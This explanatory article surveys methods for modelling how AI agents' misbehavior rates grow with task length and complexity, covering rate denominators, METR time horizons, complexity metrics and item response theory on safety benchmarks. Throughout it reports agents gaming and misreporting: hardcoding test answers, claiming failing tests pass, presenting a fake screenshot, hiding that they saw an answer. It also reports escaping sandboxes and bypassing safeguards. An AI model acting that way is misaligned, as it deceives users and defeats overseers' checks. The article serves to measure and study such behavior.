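# Modeling how agent misbehavior rates rise with task length and complexity

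## Agents, runs and rates of misbehavior

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, for example to read files or run commands, and choosing each next action based on the results. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Most runs involve no misbehavior, but in some the agent breaks a rule that its user set, crosses a safety limit or passes off unfinished work as finished. Several research groups have found more misbehavior on long or hard tasks than on short, easy ones. To model this relation, a researcher writes a formula that predicts the chance of misbehavior from a measure of a task's length or complexity, fits it to recorded runs, and checks it against tasks not used in the fitting. Most of the methods come from psychological testing, which infers a person's traits from many answers, and from the statistics of survival times.

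### What counts as misbehavior

Misbehavior is an action that breaks an instruction, rule or safety limit, or that fakes success. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that parses dates, and the agent reports that every test passes when the test for 29 February still fails. The record of the run may show that the agent ran the wrong test file and mistook its clean result for that of the whole suite, which is a careless but honest error. The false report is misbehavior if the record instead shows that the agent saw the failure and reasoned that the user was unlikely to rerun the suite.

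The agent could also add a line that returns the expected answer whenever the input is 29 February of the year in the test. The test would then pass, but the bug would remain. This is called reward hacking, which means satisfying the test or score of a task while defeating its purpose. If we looked only at the score, we would count this run as a success.

The agent's capability and propensity both affect which of these runs occurs. Capability is what an agent is able to do, in this case whether it can find and fix the bug. Propensity is how strongly it tends towards a kind of behavior when it has the choice, in this case whether it fakes a result once the repair has failed. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), more capability always helps an agent succeed, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can make it fail. For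 example, too much risk aversion can stop an agent from acting, and too little can make it reckless. The paper also criticizes the usual practice of reporting a propensity as one average over a set of prompts, because the average depends on which situations the set contains and mixes propensity with capability when those situations vary in difficulty. If the coding agent repairs the bug at the first attempt, for instance, it never faces the choice of faking a result, so an observer learns little about what it would have done if the repair had failed.

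METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a rule for sorting real runs. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the examples of breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), bypassing safeguards and using exploits to reach the internet. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide what it did, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing an approach because it lowers the risk of getting caught.

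The coding agent that hides a failing test scores on deception but hardly at all on overreach, and the reverse would be true of an agent that openly used an administrator's password without permission. METR found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. The newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes two of the incidents. In one, an agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that the work was done. In the other, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

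Each axis has four tiers, set by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for conduct within the bounds of the task. Agents that subvert routine security or monitoring rank higher, and those that resist an active human investigation or an attempted shutdown are in the top tier. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. The overreach score depends on how difficult a person would find the same feat, and the deception score on how difficult it would be to detect the deception reliably. Opus 4.7 was itself the agent in seven of the incidents. In five incidents, the agent did something that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs.

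This working definition is usable, but it depends heavily on the word "knowingly". That word excludes honest errors, but a grader can apply it only where the record shows what the agent had seen and how it reasoned, and METR concedes that the public material on many incidents is thin. The collection is also not a random sample. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, picking those that looked most interesting from a larger pool with more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, and companies shared two anonymously. METR gathered the incidents for a pilot assessment in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part on terms that let any of them redact information or withdraw silently. The 44 incidents therefore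 show what kinds of misbehavior occur and how severe they get, but not how often they occur, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from.

### Rates and their denominators

Unless otherwise stated, the misbehavior rate is the share of runs with at least one act of misbehavior. This measure can be badly misleading when runs differ in length.

Two hypothetical agents each misbehave in 10 of 100 runs, once in each of those 10. Agent A does 20-step jobs that would take a person 15 minutes, and its users typically give it five jobs per session, meaning one continuous stretch of work with the agent. Agent B does 200-step jobs that would take a person five hours, and its users give it one job per session.

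| Denominator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Per run | 10% | 10% |
| Per step | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Per session | about 41%, if runs are independent | 10% |
| Per hour of human work | 0.4 acts | 0.02 acts |

The two agents have equal rates in the first row. In the second, A's rate is ten times B's, because A's ten bad acts occur in 2,000 steps and B's in 20,000. In the last row it is twenty times B's, because B's jobs also take a person twice as long per agent step (90 seconds, against 45 for A's). The session figure is the least certain, because it depends on how A's bad runs are spread across sessions. The share of bad sessions could be as low as 10% if those runs cluster in the same few sessions, as they might when one user gives A an impossible assignment and keeps retrying. It reaches 50% if no two occur in the same session.

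Which of these rates to use depends on the purpose. Someone who accepts or rejects finished work needs the rate per run. Someone building a monitor that inspects each action needs the rate per step, which also determines how rare misbehavior is among the actions inspected. For a company weighing the harm against the work it gets done, acts per human hour come closest to the right measure. A difference between the rate per run on short tasks and the rate per run on long tasks does not by itself show a change in the agent's tendency to misbehave.

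A less obvious mistake is to count only successful runs. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes a METR figure of cheating in 16% of runs on the hardest tasks, but this is a percentage of successful runs, not all runs. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass in 5% of all runs, whatever the task. On short tasks it also succeeds honestly in 80% of runs, so cheating accounts for 5 of every 85 successes, or 6%. On long tasks honest success drops to 15%, so cheating accounts for 5 of every 20 successes, or 25%, even though the agent cheats no more often.

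### Log-odds and the time horizon

Rates are awkward to put on a straight line, because the line sooner or later passes below 0% or above 100%. The standard remedy is to convert the rate $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and draw the line there. A rate of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, a rate of 10% about −2.2, and a rate of 50% exactly 0. Converting back gives the logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

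where $x$ is the log-odds. The curve has the shape of a stretched S, flat near both ends and steepest at 50%. Equal steps in log-odds are therefore unequal steps in percentage points. Adding 2.2 takes an agent from 10% to 50%, but the same addition takes one that starts at 1% only to about 8%. A low and barely moving misbehavior rate can thus hide a steady climb on the scale where the model is linear.

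METR's time horizon is the best-known use of this curve on agents, and it concerns success. It goes back to Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, from picking out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-processor code (8 hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate. Each agent then made about eight runs per task, scored as success or failure. To these results they fitted

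$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $t$ the human time for the task, $\beta$ the steepness of the agent's curve and $h$ its horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. So the time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time. The method borrows from item response theory, the branch of psychological testing that infers a respondent's trait and a question's difficulty together from the answers, except that Kwa and colleagues took difficulty directly from the human clock.

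OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of 110 minutes. The horizon for GPT-2, from 2019, was 2 seconds, and horizons doubled about every seven months between the two models. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, it would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks, and 20% of tasks lasting a little over nine hours. Each doubling of task length would then lower the log-odds of success by about 0.6.

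Those values are long out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with a suite that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates, so the length of the longest tasks is uncertain. On the older suite, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to tell strong agents apart. The trend is more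 certain than the individual values. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reworked METR's human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curves for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A study of misbehavior confined to tasks in that range might well find no trend simply because the tasks barely differ in difficulty.

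METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, and that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because tasks differ in this way, the curve doesn't give a hazard rate, which is the chance that the first error comes at the next step given none so far. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a comparison across tasks cannot separate risk that changes during a task from differences between tasks.

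### A curve for misbehavior

On paper the transfer is simple. Replace success with misbehavior, let $m$ be the misbehavior rate, and fit

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = a + b\,\log_2 t.$$

The main parameter is $b$, the amount that each doubling of task length adds to the log-odds of misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of 15-minute tasks and $b$ is 0.5, the predicted rate for eight-hour tasks, which are five doublings longer, is 20%. The predicted rate would reach 50% at about 55 hours, which is the analogue of the time horizon.

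That last number would be nearly useless because misbehavior occurs in only a few percent of runs. METR does not publish horizons for 99% success, where failures are similarly rare, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. One METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs, so a misbehavior rate of 1% would leave about ten bad runs from which to estimate a slope. Misbehavior also takes more work to label than success. Software can score most of METR's tasks automatically, but to find reward hacks, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs before deciding whether to change the score.

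Even a well-measured slope could have several explanations. Longer runs might only give an agent more chances to misbehave. With a constant, independent chance of 0.5% at each step, an agent misbehaves in about 10% of 20-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs. Agents might also fail more often on longer tasks. An agent that fakes a result in half of the tasks it cannot solve will do so in 5% of runs if it solves 90% of the tasks, and in 30% if it solves only 40%, with no change in its propensity to fake results when it fails. Or the propensity itself might grow as tasks get longer, which would be the most worrying explanation and the hardest to establish. Can a misbehavior curve distinguish these explanations, and would a slope fitted on fifteen-minute tasks still hold for a task that takes a week?

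## Ways to measure how complex a task is

To model how misbehavior rises with task complexity, a researcher needs a complexity metric, which assigns each task a number. Several metrics exist, and they can rank the same two tasks in opposite order. Copying 500 addresses into a web form takes many steps, none of them hard, whereas finding one wrong sign in a tax calculation may take only three steps but be too hard for most agents.

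Benchmarks have tested many of these metrics against whether agents complete tasks correctly. The results don't show how the metrics relate to misbehavior, even when the benchmark is labeled a safety benchmark, because an honest mistake lowers the score as much as a violation does.

### Human completion time

Human completion time, the metric behind the time horizon, works for almost any task and has a unit everyone understands, but timing skilled people is expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, reports that researchers disagree about whether completion times on benchmark tasks carry over to messier real work.

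Completion time also doesn't show why a task takes long, so an hour of typing counts the same as an hour of debugging. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three decision tasks about a simulated factory, to solve with either a dashboard or a chatbot. The tasks took 101, 194 and 359 seconds on average, nearly doubling each time. The managers' accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.49. A line fitted to the first two tasks, using the logarithm of time, would have predicted an accuracy of about 0.8 on the third.

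### Required steps

The number of required steps in a task is the fewest that would complete it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the intrinsic horizon and takes it from expert demonstrations, a solver program or a formal specification of the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an intrinsic horizon of 8 actions, from the search to the checkout, however many actions an agent takes.

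Step counts are hard to compare across kinds of work. Wang and colleagues note that a robot agent may reliably move one colored cube but fail completely when the task needs three moves in sequence, while web agents cope with a similar number of steps. The count also depends on the agent's tools. One shell command can rename a thousand files, a job that would take thousands of clicks in a graphical interface.

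The number of steps also doesn't measure how much an agent has to remember. *The Horizon Gap* points out that the steps a task requires, the text a model can attend to at once and the information that persists between steps can vary independently. For instance, the software around a model can fit a long task into a short context by summarizing as it goes. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore compares the length of the action sequence and the number of subgoals with five metrics of how well agents keep track of a task's state. The agents it tested were fairly good at choosing actions that were possible at that moment but had trouble avoiding redundant ones, which suggests that they lost track of what they had already done.

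### Dependencies and branching

A step count is the same for ten independent lookups as for ten lookups that each need the previous result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* by drawing the plan for a task as a graph. Each tool call is a node, and an arrow runs from one call to another that needs its output. Depth is the number of calls on the longest chain, and breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth.

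Their example is the question of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The plan has four calls. Call $a_1$ looks up Google, $a_2$ looks up Instagram, $a_3$ follows the link from Instagram to its parent company, and $a_4$ compares the two companies:

$$a_2 \rightarrow a_3 \rightarrow a_4 \leftarrow a_1$$

The longest chain runs through $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3. Four calls in a single chain would have a depth of 4 and a breadth of 1, while four independent calls would have a depth of 1 and a breadth of 4. Depth matters because an error early in a chain can spoil everything after it. With more breadth, the agent has more separate strands to track and eventually merge.

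*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that depth predicts performance. Its benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and calendars. It counts sequential "turns", each of which is a group of tool calls at the same level of dependency in the reference plan, rather than an exchange with the user. The number of turns is therefore the depth of the graph, and the question about Google and Instagram would count as three turns. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 on scenarios with one turn to 51.2 on those with seven. The paper gives this breakdown only for that model, and since most scenarios have one to three turns, the figure for seven is probably based on few scenarios.

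The paper describes planning over many steps as the main safety bottleneck, which is a stronger claim than its score supports. A run counts as correct if the answer is right and the tool calls match the reference plan in selection, arguments and order. Nearly half of Opus 4.5's failures were required calls that it never made. If an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, it may have forgotten the check or knowingly skipped it, and the score is the same either way. The 31-point drop therefore shows a decline in correctness and can't be used to determine a misbehavior rate.

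*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of dependencies more directly, though on models that are now old. It compared tasks whose tool calls could all run in parallel with tasks in which some calls needed the results of others. Dependencies lowered accuracy by 28.7 points on average. GPT-4.1 solved 58.6% of the parallel tasks, 25.0% of the purely serial ones and 20.2% of those that mixed the two. The serial scores move in steps of 6.25 points, so there were probably only about 16 such tasks. Claude 3.7 did better on serial tasks (62.5%) than on parallel ones (43.6%). Yu and colleagues report that it could not issue calls in parallel, so the apparent effect of a task's structure can depend on how an agent calls its tools.

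Measuring depth requires a reference plan, and a task with several good solutions has several graphs. Naik and colleagues avoided this problem by removing scenarios with more than one equally valid path, but this also removes much of what makes real work open-ended. Deep tasks are also scarce. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined three existing datasets for training agents to use tools and found that more than 90% of the samples had a longest chain of 0 to 2. A researcher who drew tasks from such a dataset would have almost no variation in depth from which to estimate a slope.

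Wang, Bai and colleagues measure branching by counting the largest number of decision points on any path through a task. A purely sequential task scores 1, while a task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" scores 3. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models in four domains and found that performance declined as tasks got longer. But they lengthened the tasks by raising this count, so the decline could come from the extra steps, the extra decisions or both.

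More choice can also make a task easier. Figliè and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between two similarly rated pairs of headphones who flips a coin instead of reading a detailed comparison. This kind of freedom may affect misbehavior more than the number of branches does, because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut only if the task makes one possible.

### Tools and lines of code

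The number of tools can mean either how many an agent needs or how many it has available. GuardianAgentBench counts the tools available, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in those with seven. Naik and colleagues conclude that depth is the more serious obstacle because it goes with a steeper drop. However, the seven-tool scenarios are different jobs, rather than the one-tool jobs with six tools added. In the customer-service example that they print in full, the agent needs all three of its tools, so part of the decline may come from longer jobs.

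*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding irrelevant tools to the same tasks. Its 47 tasks are set in simulated applications for shopping, messaging, flights and the like. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with more than 300 tools available, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely did not. A complexity metric can therefore predict failure in one generation of models but not in the next.

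Cutting the list of tools did not help either. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55% of the tasks when it could see every tool. It completed 13% when a search program gave it only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, probably because the search missed tools for intermediate steps not stated in the request.

*ComplexMCP* also reports a "misbehaving rate", the number of items in the environment that the agent wrongly changed divided by the number it should have changed. This is a poor measure for a misbehavior curve because it rises when an agent accidentally buys a banana left in the shopping cart from an earlier session, but not when an agent lies about having finished. An agent can also get a low rate by doing little. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of any model, at 1.4%, but it often gave up early and made only 2.6 valid tool calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

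For coding tasks, the easiest metric to compute is the number of lines in a reference solution, which the benchmark SpecBench uses. But it is a weak measure of how hard the solution is to find. A one-line fix that takes a day of debugging would count as simpler than 400 lines of routine code written in an hour. The same program also needs more lines in some languages than in others, so the metric works best for comparing tasks within one language and one type of project.

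### Combining several properties

A task can be complex in several ways at once, and some researchers add them up. Wood's 1986 scheme for the study of human work distinguishes three kinds of complexity. Component complexity counts the acts a task requires and the pieces of information, or cues, that each act depends on. Coordinative complexity covers the dependencies between acts, and dynamic complexity covers changes in the task while someone is doing it.

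Figliè and colleagues applied this scheme to their three factory tasks. They held the data fixed during each task, which makes dynamic complexity zero, and calculated

$$C = C_{\text{component}} + 2\,C_{\text{coordinative}},$$

where the component term adds up the different cues needed in each act. The easiest task asks on which day in May the factory consumed the most. It has one act with three cues and no dependencies, so its score is 3.

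In the middle task, the manager picks the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down, and a second choice. The task has two acts, which use four different cues. Cues used by both acts are counted once for each, so the total is 7. One act depends on the other, so the score is 7 + 2×1 = 9. In the hardest task, the manager assigns three repair crews to three machines from different families. Its five acts use 19 cues, counted the same way, and have six dependencies between them, so the score is 19 + 2×6 = 31.

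Accuracy falls as the scores rise, so the scores put the tasks in the right order, and the large jump from 9 to 31 coincides with the large fall in accuracy. But three tasks are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the weight of 2 is Wood's suggestion rather than a value fitted to these results. Figliè and colleagues acknowledge that practice and fatigue could have affected the results, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. The time limits may have contributed too, since they were about twice the typical time from a pilot study for the first two tasks but only 1.7 times for the third.

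Instead of a single score, Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, label each task with the factors that make it difficult. Their benchmark has 134 tasks for personal assistants, and there are six possible factors:

- the task depends on several services
- the starting state contains errors or gaps
- the user leaves part of the goal unstated
- the agent has to keep stored knowledge up to date
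- something changes or breaks during the run
- the agent has to check its result again after such a change

Each of 17 models ran three times on each task. Average scores, out of 100, were 11.6 points lower where a task depended on several services, 17.4 lower where part of the goal was unstated, 17.0 lower with disruptions during the run and 20.6 lower where the agent had to recheck its result. The last two figures come from fewer tasks. Scores also fell as tasks combined more of these factors. For the five strongest models, the mean score dropped from 0.83 (out of 1) on tasks with none to 0.62 on those with two.

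For the strongest models, these factors explained 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks and subject area explained 9.6%, leaving about 72% unexplained. For the weakest six models, subject area explained slightly more than these factors did, 17.7% compared with 16.1%.

A metric based on length would miss some of these factors, so a misbehavior curve fitted to length alone could not account for them. For example, an unstated goal lowered scores a great deal but hardly changed how the runs looked. Agents took plausible steps towards the wrong result.

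LiveClawBench also shows how a performance score can mix ability with restraint. According to Long and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 sometimes lost points because they worked out the right action but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. The benchmark has 12 separate safety tasks, in which violations such as leaking private data reduce the score for completing the work. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the best model overall, scored 51.3 on these tasks, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. But a low score can mean either a violation or unfinished work, and 12 tasks are far too few to show how violations vary with six factors.

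Language models can also rate how much of each ability a task demands, which can put tasks and agents on a common scale.

### Required steps and steps taken

The number of steps an agent took is the easiest figure to get, because every log contains it. But it is a poor measure of the task's complexity, because it also depends on how the agent behaved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

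In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A researcher who measured complexity by the number of actions would class this as a long task because of the agent's mistake.

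The same error could make misbehavior appear to rise with task length even when the task never changes. Suppose an agent attempts a single 20-step task 100 times. In 60 runs it finishes honestly in 20 steps. In the other 40 it gets stuck and takes 80 steps, and in 10 of those it ends up faking a result. The misbehavior rate is 0% in the short runs and 25% in the long ones, so a plot of misbehavior against steps taken would seem to show a strong effect of task length. The bias can also go the other way. If an agent cheats early, for example by writing the expected answer into the code at step 5, its run is very short, so it would seem to misbehave more on short tasks.

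Existing results suggest that the gap between required steps and steps taken is large and differs between agents. In LiveClawBench, weaker models often took more steps without earning better scores, and models that repeated themselves in loops tended to score lower. To test the effect of agent design, Otani and colleagues compared agents that plan one tool call at a time with agents that write the whole plan first and replan only when a call fails. Accuracy was about the same across graphs of different depth and breadth, but planning one call at a time used two to three times as many tokens. Dependency depth can also vary with the agent's behavior if it is measured from recorded runs. Shi and colleagues had a language model identify the dependencies between the calls in each recorded interaction. That suits their purpose of describing training data, but if an agent skips a required check,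 the recorded chain gets shorter even though the task hasn't changed.

Researchers can compute a task's complexity from a reference plan before any agent starts, so that the agent's behavior doesn't affect the measurement. The number of steps an agent takes is still useful for estimating risk per step, because it measures how many chances the agent had to misbehave.

### Separating length from difficulty

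Long tasks are usually also hard ones, and this is a problem even for a metric that has nothing to do with the agent's behavior. Suppose the log-odds of misbehavior depend on both the length $t$ and a difficulty score $d$:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = a + b\,\log_2 t + c\,d.$$

If difficulty $d$ rises by $k$ with every doubling of length, a researcher who leaves it out will estimate a slope of $b + ck$ for length. With $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, length itself has no effect, but the estimated slope is 0.5, as steep as the earlier example curve that rose from 2% to 20%.

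Adding $d$ to the model solves this only if the tasks include some long easy ones and some short hard ones, and if difficulty is measured without using the same agent's results. Long and colleagues labeled their tasks easy, medium or hard by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, so that model necessarily scores lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The labels seem to hold for other models too, none of which averaged more than 27.7 out of 100 on the hard tasks.

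Longer sequences of tasks can also differ from shorter ones in other ways. In *C³-Bench*, each additional task in a sequence lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average. But Yu and colleagues note that agents had to recall information from much earlier mostly in the third and fourth tasks, so the number of tasks alone cannot explain the drop.

Some benchmarks control length and difficulty by design. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) sets length by the number of hidden slots the agent has to fill, and difficulty by a budget of decoys, or misleading options. Performance fell as either increased, across 13 models and six domains. This is the clearest evidence that both affect success. Varying the same two settings could show whether both also affect misbehavior, if the tasks offered a way to cheat.

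*UltraHorizon* (2025) instead varies the number of hidden rules an agent must discover in a grid world, from one to five, and allows unlimited attempts. Scores dropped sharply as rules were added, which the paper attributes mainly to the difficulty of sustaining reasoning and memory over a long task. The separation is less clean than in *AgentCE-Bench*, because five rules acting together may be harder to tell apart than one rule on its own.

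Another design makes tasks longer by repeating simple work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a synthetic task to measure how many turns a model can carry out correctly, and larger models completed more turns. The paper cautions that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Wang, Bai and colleagues come closer to real work by joining several independent tasks into one, so that each part stays as hard as it was. Joining tasks still adds some work. After stacking cubes, for example, a robot may have to check that it did not knock over a cylinder it needs for the next part.

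Joining tasks would suit a study of misbehavior because it gives a baseline. If an agent cheats on 1% of single tasks, repetition alone should produce cheating in about 18% of runs that join 20 such tasks. A much higher rate would suggest that the length of the run itself makes the agent more likely to cheat.

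## Item response models of safe and unsafe behavior

Item response theory can estimate difficulty without timing humans, so it also works for items with no natural length, such as a request for help with a crime. Several research groups have recently applied it to safety tests of language models. Their results bear on whether one number can describe a language model's tendency to misbehave or whether each kind of misbehavior needs its own number, which is a question to settle before fitting any misbehavior curve.

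### The two-parameter model

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each item, usually a prompt. A cell contains 1 if the response was safe and 0 if it was unsafe. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives the probability of a safe response as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ the latent trait of the language model (how safe it is), $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination. These $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to the intercept and slope of the earlier misbehavior curve. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the probability is 50%, whatever the discrimination.

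Suppose an item has difficulty $b = 1$ and discrimination $a = 1.5$. A language model with $\theta = 0$ responds safely with probability $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 18%. At $\theta = 1$ the probability is 50%, and at $\theta = 2$ it is 82%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item would separate the three models much less clearly. The log-odds of an unsafe response are $a(b-\theta)$, which is linear in the item's difficulty, just as the log-odds in the earlier curve were linear in the logarithm of task length.

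The difficulty of an item on a safety test, $b$, is how safe a model must be to respond to it safely. Even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely to items with a high $b$ (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*). A difficult item on a mathematics test is one that few people can solve, but a safe response may take no skill, since a one-line refusal is often enough. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions would probably have a low difficulty because almost every language model refuses it, while the same request hidden in a long story would have a higher one.

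The trait also depends on what the scorer counts as safe. One of the six benchmarks, WMDP, contains multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A language model can therefore score high on the "safety" trait on this benchmark because it knows little biology.

### Estimating traits and items together

The table contains only ones and zeros, and $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ are all unknown. Working out how difficult an item is requires knowing how safe the language models that failed it are, which in turn requires knowing the difficulty of the items.

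Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, get around this with marginal maximum likelihood. They assume that $\theta$ is normally distributed across language models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program can then calculate the probability of each row of the table for any trial values of $a$ and $b$, averaged over the distribution of $\theta$. It adjusts $a$ and $b$ until the whole table is as probable as possible. Then it holds them fixed and finds the most probable $\theta$ for each language model, given its row.

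The assumed distribution also sets the scale. Without it, adding 1 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ would leave the predictions unchanged. A $\theta$ of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation safer than the average language model in the study, which may not be safe enough for a given use.

Spagliardi and colleagues write out the final step, in which the items are fixed and only $\theta$ is unknown. From a starting guess, they compute

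$$s = -\theta + \sum_j a_j(x_j - P_j), \qquad H = 1 + \sum_j a_j^2 P_j(1-P_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the response to item $j$ and $P_j$ its predicted probability of being safe. They add $s/H$ to $\theta$ and repeat until it stops changing. The $-\theta$ in the formula for $s$ pulls the estimate towards the average.

A language model that has not yet answered any items has an estimate of 0. If its first item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, a safe response raises the estimate to about 0.84. An unsafe response lowers it only to about −0.21, because an average language model usually fails this item. After hundreds of responses, the pull towards the average has little effect on the estimate.

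Each item's contribution to $H$, $a^2P(1-P)$, is its information about $\theta$. It is greatest when $P = 0.5$, and at that point the item with discrimination 1.5 is nine times as informative as one with 0.5. An adaptive test always chooses the remaining item that is most informative at the current estimate of $\theta$. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 harmful prompts, six items chosen this way ranked new language models almost as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. The gain varies a lot between benchmarks. Random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench, and did better on SafetyBench once the subsets were large.

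Adaptive tests would save the most time when testing agents, because a single item can be a run that lasts hours. But someone must first run many agents on all the items to estimate $a$ and $b$. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that these values depend on the group of models tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items.

Because misbehavior is rare, most agents will score close to perfect, but the 2PL can still separate them. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 language models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimates of $\theta$ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues count this as an advantage over raw scores. The advantage is fragile, because a gap of nearly five units in $\theta$ can rest on only about 42 responses, the difference between scores of 99.9% and 95.7% on the 1,000 items.

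### Eight benchmarks and 192 language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their study as the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests so far. They gave 192 language models 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, with one response per item, and dropped items that did not separate any models, which left 5,067. They then fitted a 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight estimates of $\theta$. Finally, they ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, to look for a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between the eight estimates.

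One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its error on a standard index of misfit was 0.32, where values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, and named them after the benchmarks that belong to each:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
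| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

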